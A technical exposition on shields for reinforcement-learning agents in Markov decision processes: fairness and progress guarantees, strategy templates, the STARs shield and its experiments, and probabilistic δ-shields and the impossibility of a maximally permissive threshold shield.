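By the same retry argument as for a winning policy, the probability of not reaching the goal within k · n steps is at most (1 − (εp)ⁿ)ᵏ, and the expected time to reach it is at most n/(εp)ⁿ.

This bound is often far too pessimistic. If the robot chooses uniformly among its allowed actions, then ε = 1/3, p = 0.3 and n = 3, and the bound on the expected time is 3,000 steps. Starting from the corridor, the robot needs 4.8 steps on average. Carr and colleagues point out that the fairness guarantee sets no upper limit on the number of steps, and a bound on the average does not set one either. To compute the bound, the designer must also know ε and p, neither of which is in the transition graph.

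In some models, however, the expected wait does grow exponentially. One example is a passage of d cells with the goal beyond the last cell, where the robot can either step forward or go back to the first cell. The robot always has a path to the goal, so the shield allows both actions. To reach the goal, the robot has to step forward d times in a row. If it chooses between the actions with a fair coin, this takes 2^(d+1) − 2 steps on average, which is 2,097,150 steps for 20 cells. The bound for n = d + 1 states is only about n times this average.

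The agent is the only source of randomness in this passage. A policy that always steps forward surely reaches the goal in 20 steps, so the other two million steps or so occur because the agent chooses without knowing the way.

The wait can be exponential even when a mistake sets the agent back only one step. *Curious Explorer* (2021) uses a test environment where one action in four moves the agent a step forward and the other three move it a step back. If a step back from the start leaves the agent where it is, an agent that chooses uniformly at random needs an average of 3^(d+1) − 2d − 3 actions to get d steps from the start. This is 716 actions for d = 5, about 177,000 for d = 10 and more than 10 billion for d = 20. Because the agent drifts backwards on average, each extra step of distance roughly triples the wait.

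An agent that explores only occasionally can do much worse than one that acts at random. In a passage of five cells where mistakes lead back to the first cell, an agent that chooses between forward and back by flipping a fair coin needs 62 steps on average to get through. If the agent's value estimates favor going back and it picks one of the two actions at random on 10% of steps, it steps forward with probability 0.05 and needs about 3.4 million steps on average.

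Experience may not correct such estimates before the agent first reaches the goal. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) describes a "combination lock", in which the agent earns a reward only after a particular sequence of actions, and credits the construction to Koenig and Simmons. If Q-learning's estimates all start at zero, they stay at zero until the agent happens to perform the whole sequence. *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) cites a 1991 proof by Whitehead that, in a class of such tasks, Q-learning with a fixed rate of random exploration needs a number of observations exponential in the length of the shortest solution.

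A progress shield removes only some of these difficulties. In the combination lock of *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), one action advances the agent along a chain of length H and the other ends the episode. Occasional random exploration needs on the order of 2ᴴ episodes to achieve more than trivial performance. If the end of the chain is the goal, the wrong action makes it unreachable, so an almost-sure shield blocks that action everywhere and the agent goes straight to the end. In the passage and in *Curious Explorer*'s environment, the agent can undo every mistake, so the shield blocks nothing and the time to reach the goal remains exponential.

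### How randomizing loses a sure guarantee

In the corridor, C, the robot can surely reach G in one step by walking. If it tosses a fair coin at each step, walking on heads and pausing on tails, it needs two steps on average and still arrives with probability one. But this policy allows a run in which every toss lands tails and the robot never reaches G, so the guarantee is only almost-sure.

Both actions have only one outcome, so this loss comes from the policy's randomness. In a deterministic environment, the sure and almost-sure winning regions are the same, but a randomized policy can still guarantee only almost-sure progress from states where sure progress is possible.

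The coin can matter in practice. If the robot's battery lasts ten steps in the corridor, flipping the coin leaves a 1/1024 chance that the battery runs out before the robot reaches G, a risk the robot would avoid by always walking.

Randomness cannot help with a sure guarantee either. The guarantee covers every run the policy allows, so if a randomized policy surely reaches the goal, any deterministic policy that always picks one of the actions it might have taken does too. Randomizing is harmless when every option makes progress, as it would if the corridor had two doors that both led to G. It is also harmless if the agent limits its coin tosses, though this requires memory for a counter. For example, a robot that tosses the coin at most nine times and then walks regardless always arrives within ten steps.

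A sure shield therefore cannot rely on fair policies for progress, even though it allows only actions that keep the sure guarantee available. A shield that modifies the agent's distribution must eventually leave only the actions required for progress. As the agent keeps neglecting a required action, the shield of Anand and colleagues raises that action's probability and sets to zero any probability that falls to or below a threshold. After finitely many visits, only required actions remain, so the agent is certain to take one.

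### Memory or randomness for several goals

When the agent must revisit several goals forever, randomness can replace memory. The robot that has to visit both ends of a building infinitely often can use one bit of memory to alternate between them. Without memory, it can toss a coin each time it reaches the middle and still visit both ends infinitely often with probability one.

If each end is one step from the middle, both policies visit each end once every four steps on average. The alternating robot never takes longer, so its guarantee is sure. The coin-tossing robot may stay away from one end for any number of steps, and its guarantee is only almost sure. With ten goals around a central hub, a robot that remembers its place in the round visits all ten in ten trips, while one that chooses at random needs about 29 on average.

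In *Trading memory for randomness*, Chatterjee, De Alfaro and Henzinger (2004) show that randomness can replace memory for every Müller objective in MDPs. A Müller objective lists the sets of states that the run may visit infinitely often. Randomness is enough because, once the agent is in an end component whose states form one of the listed sets, picking at random among that component's actions keeps it inside and visits every state there infinitely often with probability one. The agent needs only one such component in each MEC, because it can reach that component from anywhere in the MEC.

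Randomness is harder to substitute for memory when there is an opponent. Horn (2009), in *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree*, considers games with both chance and an opponent and computes how much memory a randomized strategy needs in the worst case. In one of his examples, states carry labels a to d. The run must visit a and b infinitely often, and it may visit d infinitely often only if it also visits c infinitely often. Randomization reduces the worst-case memory for this condition from four states to two. It reduces memory much less for some other conditions. Horn cites Majumdar's result that, for any number k of labels, some game requires at least (k/2)! memory states even with a randomized strategy, which is 120 for ten labels.

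Horn's strategies save memory but take longer. When one moves at random through a game with n states, his proof guarantees only that it follows the required path with probability above (2n)⁻ⁿ, which resembles the bound for random agents under a shield. Monmege, Parreaux and Reynier (2020) also study replacing memory with randomness, in shortest-path games. The replacement matters in those games only if some steps have negative weight, since otherwise both players have optimal strategies that use neither memory nor randomness.

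For some winning conditions, a randomized strategy needs no memory, even against an opponent. These include the upward-closed conditions, under which visiting more states infinitely often never turns a winning run into a losing one. One example is visiting each of several goals infinitely often.

A fair policy under an almost-sure shield also meets every upward-closed condition. The states it visits infinitely often form a set that no allowed action can leave. A winning policy that started in this set would stay inside it, so the fair policy visits infinitely often every state that the winning policy would. Visiting other states infinitely often as well cannot violate an upward-closed condition.

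Fairness can guarantee that the agent fails if the objective requires it to stop visiting some state. Under the parity objective that lets the robot visit G only finitely often, G is still in the winning region, so the shield allows push. A fair robot keeps pushing, so with probability one it visits G infinitely often and violates the objective, although it could have met the objective by waiting.

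## Shields that force progress

A robot that randomizes over its allowed actions eventually gets up the ramp, but a greedy one may wait there forever. A shield that guarantees progress for both must at some point take an action the agent would not have chosen. Deciding when to do so is difficult because no single wait does any harm.

### A step counter and a fallback policy

The simplest solution needs a number K and a winning policy, which comes from computing the winning region. The shield lets the agent choose among its allowed actions and counts the steps since the last visit to the goal. When the count reaches K, the shield overrides the agent and follows the winning policy until the next visit. It then resets the count and returns control to the agent.

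Allowed actions keep the agent inside the winning region, so the fallback policy works from any state where it takes over. In a sure region with n states, the fallback policy needs at most n − 1 steps, so the agent reaches the goal within K + n − 1 steps on every run. With K = 10, a robot that always chooses to pause in the corridor pauses ten times before the fallback policy makes it walk. The bound also holds for agents that choose actions at random, which would have only an almost-sure guarantee without the fallback.

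On the ramp, the same shield gives an almost-sure guarantee. Getting up the ramp takes 3.3 pushes on average, so the robot arrives in at most K + 3.3 steps on average. No choice of K makes arrival sure, because the shield controls when the robot pushes but not whether a push succeeds.

The fallback policy has to keep control until the agent reaches the goal. On the divided ramp, for example, a robot that waits on the upper half slides back down. If the fallback policy took only one step each time, the forced push would lift the robot to the upper half, but an agent that always waits would then slide down again and never reach G.

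### Reward between visits

The number K also determines how much reward the agent gives up. In the Büchi variant, suppose each wait on the ramp earns 1 and every other action earns nothing. The robot can average 1 per step, but not if it pushes regularly. If it waits K times after each return to the ramp and then pushes until it succeeds, it spends an average of 4.33 steps per round pushing and returning. Its average reward is therefore K/(K + 4.33), which is 0.9 for K = 39 and 0.99 for K = 429.

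No fixed K achieves an average reward of 1, but increasing K by one after every visit to G does, because the waiting steps increasingly outnumber all others. The robot still visits G infinitely often with probability one, though less and less often. The shield then needs an unbounded counter, and therefore infinite memory.

Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018), in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, study this trade-off for an agent that must learn the rewards and transition probabilities as it acts. The agent knows the transition graph and a lower bound on the positive probabilities, and it must meet a parity objective. In one of their examples, one action keeps the objective satisfied while another may yield more reward. The agent tries each action often enough to estimate which yields more. If the second does, the agent then repeats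 a cycle of K steps with the second action and one step with the first.

In an MDP that forms a single end component, a finite-memory policy can meet the parity objective almost surely and, with probability arbitrarily close to one, earn an average reward arbitrarily close to the best possible. If the agent can meet the objective surely in such an MDP, an infinite-memory policy can do so with the same guarantee on reward.

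Křetínský and colleagues contrast this with safety, where a designer can first remove the unsafe actions and then run any learning algorithm on the rest. For parity objectives, the designer has to interleave learning and enforcement. Converting the parity objective into a safety objective would separate the two phases again, but the learned policy's reward can then be arbitrarily far from the best.

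### Why no progress shield is the most permissive

A safety shield can allow every action that any correct safety shield allows and still be safe, but progress shields cannot be combined this way. For each k, let Sₖ be the shield that allows up to k waits in a row on the ramp and then allows only push. Each Sₖ guarantees progress and allows more than the one before. A most permissive shield would have to allow everything that any Sₖ allows. After any number j of waits, Sⱼ₊₁ allows another, so the most permissive shield would too, and it would never stop a robot from waiting forever. The same argument applies to pauses in the corridor and the sure guarantee.

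A run is acceptable if every series of consecutive waits in it is finite. But a shield observes only a finite history, and any finite series of waits could be the start of an acceptable run. To prevent endless waiting, the shield has to impose a deadline, and any deadline also excludes some acceptable runs.

Phalakarn and colleagues review several ways around this problem. For parity games, a maximally permissive strategy exists among the memoryless ones, which cannot wait three times and then push. Other researchers limit how often the agent may repeat a losing loop. A third approach lists the legal choices after each history and requires the controller to choose among them fairly, the same requirement that fair policies meet.

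### Strategy templates

A strategy template describes the acceptable runs without fixing a deadline. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck introduced templates for parity games without chance in 2023. A template has three parts:

- Forbidden actions, which the agent must never take.
- Co-live actions, which the agent may take only finitely often.
- Live groups, which are sets of state-action pairs. If the agent visits the source states of a group infinitely often, it must take actions from that group infinitely often.

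A template is winning for an objective if every policy that follows it meets the objective. One winning template for the robot under the almost-sure guarantee forbids jump on the ramp and has two live groups, {walk at C} and {push at R}. The robot may wait any finite number of times before it pushes.

Live groups also stop the robot from alternating forever between turn and back, without removing either action or limiting how often the robot can take it. If the robot keeps returning to the corridor, it must eventually walk, and if it keeps returning to the ramp, it must eventually push.

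Co-live actions handle objectives that fair agents fail to satisfy. Under the parity objective that lets the robot visit G only finitely often, a template can mark push as co-live. The robot may then push finitely many times but must eventually only wait.

Different templates can describe the same runs. The robot can take turn infinitely often only if it also takes back infinitely often, so a designer can rule out the loop by marking either action or both as co-live. The choice matters under the original method for extracting a policy from a template, which deletes co-live actions. If the designer marks both, the method deletes both, although deleting one would have been enough. Phalakarn and colleagues make this point with a similar three-state example and leave the search for the smallest equivalent template to future work.

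### Templates for games with chance

Phalakarn and colleagues extend templates to stochastic games and to the almost-sure guarantee. For parity objectives, they use an earlier reduction that replaces each random draw with a short exchange between the agent and an opponent. For a Büchi objective, the opponent either picks the outcome, in which case the step counts as a visit to the goal, or lets the agent pick it. If the opponent makes every push fail, the robot gets infinitely many counted visits and wins. This is correct because an endless series of failed pushes has probability zero. Waiting has only one outcome, so the opponent can safely let the agent pick it, and the step doesn't count as a visit. The algorithm solves the resulting game, which has no randomness, computes a template for it and discards the parts that concern the exchanges. On the ramp, it finds the live group {push at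 R}.

The direct algorithm for Büchi objectives can fail to force progress, as the ramp example shows. It starts with the goal and repeatedly adds states from which every policy reaches the set almost surely, and then states with an action after which every policy does so. The ramp meets neither condition because a robot whose push has failed may wait forever. The algorithm therefore stops before adding the ramp, and its template lets the robot wait there indefinitely. A designer whose model includes retries should use the parity algorithm even for a Büchi objective.

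They also propose a randomized way to follow a template without deleting co-live actions. Every action that is not forbidden starts with weight 1, and the agent picks actions with probability proportional to their weights. Each use of a co-live action multiplies its weight by a factor α < 1, and each use of an action in a live group multiplies its weight by a factor β ≥ 1. They conclude that the probability of the agent taking a co-live action infinitely often is zero, but this does not always follow.

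Suppose push is co-live on the ramp, wait belongs to no live group, and α = 1/2. After k pushes, the robot pushes with probability 1/(2ᵏ + 1) at each step. That probability stays the same until the next push, which therefore comes after 2ᵏ + 1 steps on average. The wait is always finite, so the robot pushes infinitely often with probability one and violates the objective. To prevent this, the probability would have to fall with each visit to the ramp, whether or not the robot pushes, or drop to zero after finitely many pushes.

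### How STARs count and push

Anand and colleagues turn templates into shields called STARs ("Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields"). The designer first chooses between the two guarantees. For the sure guarantee, the algorithm computes a template for a game in which an opponent picks the outcomes. For the almost-sure guarantee, it leaves the outcomes to chance and uses the parity algorithm of Phalakarn and colleagues. The robot's sure template covers only the corridor and the goal, forbids turn and has the live group {walk at C}. The almost-sure template also covers the ramp and allows turn.

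At runtime, the shield keeps one counter for each live group and one for each co-live action. The counter of a live group records how often the agent has visited the group's source states since it last took one of its actions. The counter of a co-live action records how often the agent has taken it. Two parameters, a strength γ and a cut-off θ, determine how the shield uses the counters. When the agent proposes a distribution over actions, the shield adjusts it in four steps:

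1. It sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero, adds γ times the group's counter to each action in a live group, and subtracts γ times the action's counter from each co-live action.
2. It replaces negative values with zero and rescales the rest to sum to one.
3. It sets every probability of θ or less to zero.
4. It rescales again, and the agent draws its action from the result.

If the agent proposes only forbidden actions, the first step may leave no probability to rescale. Anand and colleagues therefore add a small probability to every action beforehand.

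Suppose the robot on the ramp proposes push with probability 0.1 and wait with probability 0.9, and the designer sets γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05. After k waits in a row, the value for push has risen to 0.1 + 0.1k, and rescaling lowers the probability of waiting to

0.9 / (1 + 0.1k).

This falls to 0.05 when k = 170. The third step then removes the wait action, so the robot has to push. The push resets the counter, and the robot may wait again if the push fails.

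The robot will practically never wait that long, because the shield raises the probability of pushing well before it removes the option to wait. The chance of 170 waits in a row is below 10⁻¹⁵⁹. On average, the robot waits 3.1 times before each push instead of 9, and it reaches G after 14 steps instead of 33.

Larger values of γ produce more frequent visits to the goal and less reward. The table uses θ = 0.05 and the Büchi variant in which each wait earns 1.

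| Strength γ | Most waits in a row | Average waits per push | Average steps between visits to G | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | no limit | 9.0 | 34.3 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 1,700 | 6.1 | 24.7 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 170 | 3.1 | 14.8 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 17 | 1.5 | 9.2 | 0.53 |

The counter returns to zero after each push, so the robot's next choice follows its own probabilities. Even a very large γ therefore does not make the robot push at every step.

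The limit on waiting does not depend on the agent's cooperation. Anand and colleagues show that when the template has only live groups, no live group's counter exceeds the larger of 1 and (1/θ − 1)/γ. For γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05 this limit is 190, which is how long the shield would let a robot that never proposed push wait.

The shield similarly limits co-live actions by subtracting a fixed amount γ from an action's probability each time the agent uses it. With γ = 0.1, ten uses reduce any probability to zero or below, so the agent can take a co-live action at most ten times. This avoids the problem with the multiplicative weights.

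The cut-off θ also affects actions that the template does not restrict. If the robot proposed a harmless action with probability 0.04, a cut-off of 0.05 would remove it. The cut-off must be smaller than one divided by the number of available actions, or it could remove all of them.

### Sure use of an action, almost-sure arrival

The cut-off matters for the guarantee even though the robot almost never triggers it. Without it, the probability of waiting would shrink towards zero but never reach it. With probability one, the robot would still either reach G or push infinitely often, but the shielded policy would allow the run on which it waits forever. With the cut-off, the robot still chooses at random, but no run contains more than 170 waits in a row, so every run that stays on the ramp uses the live group infinitely often.

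In the corridor, the robot surely reaches G if it surely uses the live group. If the robot proposes pause with probability 0.9 and walk with 0.1, the same calculation shows that the shield forces it to walk after at most 170 pauses. Since walk always leads to G, the robot arrives within 171 steps on every run.

On the ramp, the shield can ensure only that the robot keeps pushing. Every push in a run may still fail, so the robot reaches G only almost surely. Anand and colleagues state the general result that the shielded policy surely follows the template and meets the objective either surely or almost surely, depending on which game the template came from.

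### Changing the objective or the strength

Because a template consists of local conditions, a designer can often add an objective while the agent is running by taking the union of the old and new templates. The union fails if the two templates conflict, for example if one forbids the only action in a live group of the other, and the algorithm then has to compute a new template. The agent must also be in the combined winning region when the change takes effect. Anand and colleagues expect many robots to meet this requirement because they can retrace their steps and so reach a new goal from any safe position.

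Templates handle broken actuators in a similar way. If an action becomes permanently unavailable, the shield treats it as forbidden and resolves any resulting conflicts. If it fails only occasionally, the shield leaves it out of the template until it works again.

An operator can also change γ during a run, for example by raising it when the robot's battery is low and the robot needs to reach a charger. Raising γ shortens the maximum delay but does not guarantee that the robot arrives before the battery is empty. That guarantee still requires including the battery level in the model.

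### How much the shield interferes

No progress shield is the most permissive, so Anand and colleagues use two other measures of minimal interference. The shield can stay arbitrarily close to the agent's own behavior by both measures if γ and θ are small enough.

The first concerns finite histories. For any length l and any ε > 0, some γ and θ ensure that the shield lowers the probability of each history of length l by less than ε. Because these parameters depend on l, the shield can leave the agent nearly undisturbed for any finite number of steps the designer chooses, but not forever. Anand and colleagues claim this for every history that could begin a successful run, but that claim is too broad. A jump that lands on G is such a history, but the shield forbids jump and so reduces its probability to zero. The proof is sound for histories without forbidden actions.

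The second measure is the long-run average difference between the agent's distribution and the shielded one, weighted by a bounded cost. It can be made smaller than any ε if the template contains only live groups. An agent that wants to take forbidden actions will always differ from its shielded version, however small γ is. If W is the highest cost and |A| the number of actions, the proof of Anand and colleagues bounds the average by

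½ · W · |A|² · θ + W · |A| · γ / (1 − m)²,

where m < 1 is the highest probability with which the agent neglects a live group. An agent that already pushes 10% of the time has m = 0.9, which multiplies γ by 100 in this bound. If it pushes only 1% of the time, the factor is 10,000, so the designer has to choose a much smaller γ for the same assurance.

### How much reward the agent keeps

The results on reward compare the shielded policy with the agent's learned policy. They hold only if every state lies in the winning region, which a designer can ensure by restricting training to that region.

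For discounted reward, which gives less weight to later steps, suitable parameters keep the loss below any ε > 0. Suppose a robot in the corridor receives a reward of 1 for each pause, with a discount factor of 0.99. Pausing forever gives a total discounted reward of 100, and the first 459 pauses contribute more than 99 of that. A shield that lets the robot pause 459 times before sending it to the goal therefore reduces its total reward by less than 1%.

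Such a delay does not help with average reward. The robot cannot return to the corridor, so its long-run average falls from 1 to 0 once it leaves, no matter how long it stayed. Anand and colleagues therefore also require the whole MDP to be a good end component. The agent can then leave the states where it earns most, visit the goal and come back, and the shield can make these trips as rare as needed for the reward. Without jump, the Büchi variant on the ramp is an example, since the robot returns to the ramp after every visit to G.

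If an MDP has several good end components, the shield can direct the agent into one of them but cannot identify the one with the highest reward. Anand and colleagues point out that this choice requires access to the rewards, which their shield does not have. A policy designer with access to both the rewards and the objective can avoid the resulting loss of reward.

Under the sure guarantee, the designer can also choose γ and θ to ensure a minimum frequency of goal visits on every run. The almost-sure guarantee provides no such minimum, because the frequency then also depends on the transition probabilities.

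### Experiments on grids, kitchens and a lunar lander

Anand and colleagues tested the trade-off between reward and progress on 383 random grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells. On each grid, a robot followed a policy that maximized its average reward and ignored the goal. The goal region lay far from the rewards in 189 grids and close to them in 194. The robot moved for 100,000 steps from a random starting cell, first under STARs and then under a baseline that only made its policy more random.

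With either STARs or extra randomness, the robot visits the goal infinitely often with probability one in a good end component, because a policy that gives every action a fixed positive probability is fair. The experiment therefore compared the frequency of visits. At similar levels of reward, the robot visited the goal much more often under STARs. Extra randomness made it wander over the whole grid and reach the goal by accident, and could not raise the frequency of visits above a very low level. Under STARs, raising γ made visits more frequent and lowered the reward, and both effects were stronger when the goal was far from the rewards.

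These results show that directed interference wastes fewer steps than undirected exploration. Because the baseline has no information about where the goal is, the comparison does not establish how STARs performs against other progress shields. A step counter with a precomputed fallback policy would have been a more demanding baseline.

A second experiment measured how long it takes to compute the shield in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two agents cook together. The objective was to keep producing soups that follow an additional recipe. The models had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states, and computing a shield for those with millions of states took about an hour. The shield is computed only once, before deployment, and can then adjust the agent's actions using a few counters.

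The third experiment used a lunar lander whose state has eight continuous dimensions. The researchers trained a policy to land safely anywhere, then used the shield to steer the lander to a helipad at a random position. They computed the shield on a 60 × 60 grid that represented only the lander's position, and assumed each action moved the lander by one cell. The table gives the results for 200 random starts.

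| Controller | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety shield | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield kept the lander inside the environment and blocked landings outside the pad, but it did not steer towards the pad, so the difference between 31% and 87% suggests that the live groups helped, even though they came from a very crude model. The 87% is an empirical success rate for a well-chosen γ, not a guarantee, because the grid's transition graph does not match the lander's real movements and the theorems therefore do not apply.

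None of the experiments included the two closest competing tools, which Anand and colleagues report were not accessible. One is a shield by Avni and others, which also combines a learned policy with a progress objective but uses a fixed strength. The other is an online safety shield by Könighofer and others. The evidence that an adjustable strength is useful therefore comes from varying γ within Anand and colleagues' own shield.

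## Shields for reaching the goal with a required probability

From the lobby, L, no policy reaches the goal almost surely, because crossing drops the robot into the pit with probability 0.2. The almost-sure shield therefore blocks both actions there, leaving a robot that starts in L with no allowed action. A designer who accepts some risk can instead require the robot to reach G with probability at least 0.75, for example. The robot can fail by falling into the pit or by staying forever in the lobby or on the ramp. Existing probabilistic shields mostly limit the first kind of failure, so the designer has to deal with the second separately.

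### The highest probability of reaching the goal

Let x(s) be the maximal reaching probability from state s, meaning the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy achieves from there. It is 1 at the goal and 0 at any state with no path to the goal. Everywhere else it satisfies

x(s) = maxₐ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t),

because the best the agent can do is to pick the best action now and continue optimally. For the robot, x(G) = 1, x(D) = 0 and the other three equations are:

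- x(C) = max{1, x(C), x(R)}, for walk, pause and turn
- x(R) = max{0.3 + 0.7 · x(R), x(R), 0.9}, for push, wait and jump
- x(L) = max{0.8 · x(R), x(L)}, for cross and idle

The second equation requires x(R) ≥ 0.3 + 0.7 · x(R), which forces x(R) = 1, and the first forces x(C) = 1. Idling puts x(L) on both sides of the third equation, so every value of x(L) from 0.8 to 1 is a solution. The correct value is the smallest, 0.8. In general, the maximal reaching probabilities are the least solution of the equations.

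The extra solutions come from end components, the parts of the MDP where an agent can stay forever. In an end component without a goal, the agent can move between the states with certainty. Raising the values of all these states to the same higher number still satisfies the equations, because each state's value matches a neighbor's, but no policy achieves that number. Merging each such component into one state and deleting the actions that stay inside it removes the extra solutions. In the merged model, every run ends at G or D with probability one. Let x be any solution. If the agent always takes a maximizing action, the expected value of x stays constant along the run. Since x is 1 at G and 0 at D, that constant is the probability of reaching G. Under any other policy the expected value cannot rise, so x gives the maximum probability of reaching G and the solution is unique.

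Value iteration, the usual method for computing these values, starts from a guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equations. Starting from zero, it approaches the correct values from below, but starting from one, it leaves x(L) at 1 unless the designer has first merged the end components.

A shield that allows every action that preserves the maximal reaching probability does not guarantee that the robot reaches G with that probability. On the ramp, this shield allows push and wait but blocks jump, which lowers the probability from 1 to 0.9. In the lobby, it allows both crossing and idling, because crossing and then pushing succeeds with probability 0.8, and a robot that idles can still cross later with the same chance of success. But a robot that idles forever reaches G with probability zero, even though x(L) is 0.8 at every step.

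### A derivation: from reaching the goal to avoiding the pit

The main results on probabilistic shields concern the probability of reaching a bad state, so their link to reaching a goal has to be derived. This takes only the theorem that, under any policy, a run settles in an end component with probability one.

The goal and the pit each form an end component that the robot cannot leave. Every other end component contains neither, so for any policy

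Pr(reach G) = 1 − Pr(reach D) − Pr(stay forever in an end component with neither G nor D).

In a larger model, D stands for all states from which no path leads to the goal. Suppose a robot in the lobby tosses a fair coin once, idles forever after heads, and crosses and then jumps after tails. It idles forever with probability 0.5, falls into the pit with probability 0.5 · (0.2 + 0.8 · 0.1) = 0.14, and reaches G with probability 0.5 · 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.36.

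If a progress mechanism makes the last term zero, the equation becomes Pr(reach G) = 1 − Pr(reach D). Reaching G with probability at least p is then equivalent to reaching D with probability at most 1 − p. For this mechanism, the designer can either remove the actions that keep the robot in place, or keep them and use a step counter with a fallback policy. The fallback policy must maximize the probability of reaching G, so that the forced steps add no avoidable risk.

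The designer also has to enforce progress before computing the risk. Safety methods use β(s), the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state from s, which satisfies the same kind of equation with a minimum in place of the maximum. In the lobby, β(L) = min{0.2 + 0.8 · β(R), β(L)}. Since β(R) = 0, every number from 0 to 0.2 is a solution. A safety shield uses the smallest, 0, which the robot achieves by idling, so the shield would treat idle as the only safe action in L and replace cross with it. The largest solution, 0.2, is the lowest risk for a robot that has to leave, and it equals 1 − x(L). In the merged model, cross is the only action left in L, so 0.2 is the only solution.

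### Limiting the risk of each action

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action's risk with the best achievable one. An action's risk is the probability of ever reaching a bad state if the agent takes it and then acts as safely as possible. The shield, called a δ-shield, allows action a in state s if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ lowest risk of any action in s.

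The shield allows only the safest actions when δ = 1, all actions when δ = 0, and actions up to twice as risky as the safest when δ = 0.5. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action with any risk whenever δ is positive.

The test assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but the shield does not ensure this. Heck and colleagues give an example with three successive hazards. At each of the first two, the agent can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% chance of disaster, and the third has a 10% chance of disaster whatever the agent does. The lowest total risk is 0.1. Taking one optional risk raises it to 0.19, and taking both raises it to 0.271. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows each risky action, since 0.19 is less than twice 0.1, so an agent that takes both exceeds a limit of 0.2.

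The excess can be much larger. For example, in a tower with floors 0 to 10, the exit on floor k leads to the pit with probability 2ᵏ/1024 and otherwise to the goal. On every floor below the top, the robot can also climb one floor. Each climb doubles the lowest achievable risk, so the shield with δ = 0.5 always allows it. On floor 0, the robot can achieve a risk of about 0.1%, but if it keeps climbing, it ends on floor 10, where the only exit always leads to the pit.

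Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can violate the specification with high probability. A stricter test would assume the worst possible choices after each action and compare the result with a fixed limit. This would bound the risk, but they note that it might block every action in some states or restrict the agent too much. If the agent's performance stalls, they propose lowering δ temporarily and restoring it once performance improves. Lowering δ makes more actions available but does not force the agent to take any of them, so it is a heuristic that does not guarantee progress.

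Their experiments with the arcade game Pac-Man show that an agent can stay safe without completing its task. A player wins by collecting every dot without meeting a ghost. The shield used a ten-step lookahead, and the agents trained for 300 games.

| Maze and number of ghosts | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield | Average score without shield | Average score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
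| 9 × 7, one ghost | 0.04 | 0.84 | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 0.04 | 0.40 | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 0.01 | 0.07 | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 0.00 | 0.00 | −129 | 340 |

In the small mazes, surviving longer often let the player finish the game. In the largest one, the shield raised the score substantially but did not produce a measurable number of wins. Jansen and colleagues explain that, with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead cannot stop them from surrounding the player before the game is finished.

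### Why no threshold shield is both safe and maximally permissive

An ideal shield would keep the total risk within the limit under every policy and would not change any policy that already stays within the limit. Heck and colleagues use a five-state MDP to prove that no such shield exists in general.

Suppose the robot is in a hall with a single action, which leads to a left room or a right room with probability 0.5 each. Each room has stairs to the goal and a chute to the pit. The limit on the probability of reaching the pit is 0.5. The robot has four deterministic policies.

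| Left room | Right room | Probability of the pit | Probability of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| stairs | stairs | 0 | 1 |
| chute | stairs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| stairs | chute | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| chute | chute | 1 | 0 |

The second policy respects the limit, so the ideal shield must let the robot take the chute in the left room. The third also respects it, so the shield must let the robot take the chute in the right room. A shield that allows both leaves the fourth policy unchanged, and the robot is then certain to fall into the pit. The shield cannot distinguish the second policy from the fourth when the robot is in the left room, because the two differ only in the right room.

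Heck and colleagues extend the result to every limit ν strictly between 0 and 1 by adding a lottery before the rooms. The hall leads to each room with probability x, to the pit with probability ν − x, and to the goal otherwise, where x is the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2. The total risk is at most ν exactly when the risk within the rooms is at most 0.5.

The same proof applies to reaching a goal. In this model the robot always reaches G or D within two steps, so Pr(reach G) = 1 − Pr(reach D) holds without any progress mechanism. Therefore, no shield can ensure that the robot reaches G with probability at least 0.5 under every policy and also leave unchanged every policy that already meets this bound.

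### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield observes only one path, so it must rely on an assumption about the agent's choices on the others. Heck and colleagues define one shield that uses a best-case assumption and another that uses a worst-case one.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of avoidable risk. At each step, it adds the amount by which the agent's choice raises the lowest achievable risk, multiplied by the probability of having reached that point. The shield accepts choices as long as the total stays at or below the budget ν − β(s₀), where β(s₀) is the lowest achievable risk at the start, and afterwards allows only the safest actions. It does not change policies that stay within the risk limit ν, but other policies may still exceed the limit when shielded. In the two-room example, the budget is 0.5 and taking the chute in either room uses 0.5 · 1 = 0.5,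 so the shield accepts the chute in both rooms and the total risk is 1.

The pessimistic shield starts from the highest possible risk and tracks how much the agent's choices have reduced it. It permits risky actions only once these reductions have brought the worst-case risk within the limit. This guarantees safety under every policy, but in the two-room example the shield never allows the chute, because it calculates the risk as if the robot would have taken the chute in the other room.

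Saturated shields fall between the two. They are safe, but would become unsafe if they left any additional policy unchanged. One saturated shield allows the chute only in the left room, another only in the right room, and a third in both rooms with probability at most one half in each. None is better in general, since each allows policies that the others block. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit, but for MDPs with cycles the proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no algorithm.

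The algorithm approximates a saturated shield step by step. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and considers recorded choices one at a time. It accepts a choice if the worst policy allowed by the enlarged shield stays within the limit. The order matters because an early choice can use up risk that a later, more useful one needs. The offline version works from a log of the agent's behavior, and the online version adds new choices after each episode.

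The online version cannot safely add choices during an episode. In the two-room example, a shield updated during a run would accept the chute in whichever room the robot enters, because it has not yet allowed any risk in the other room. The robot would therefore fall into the pit on every run.

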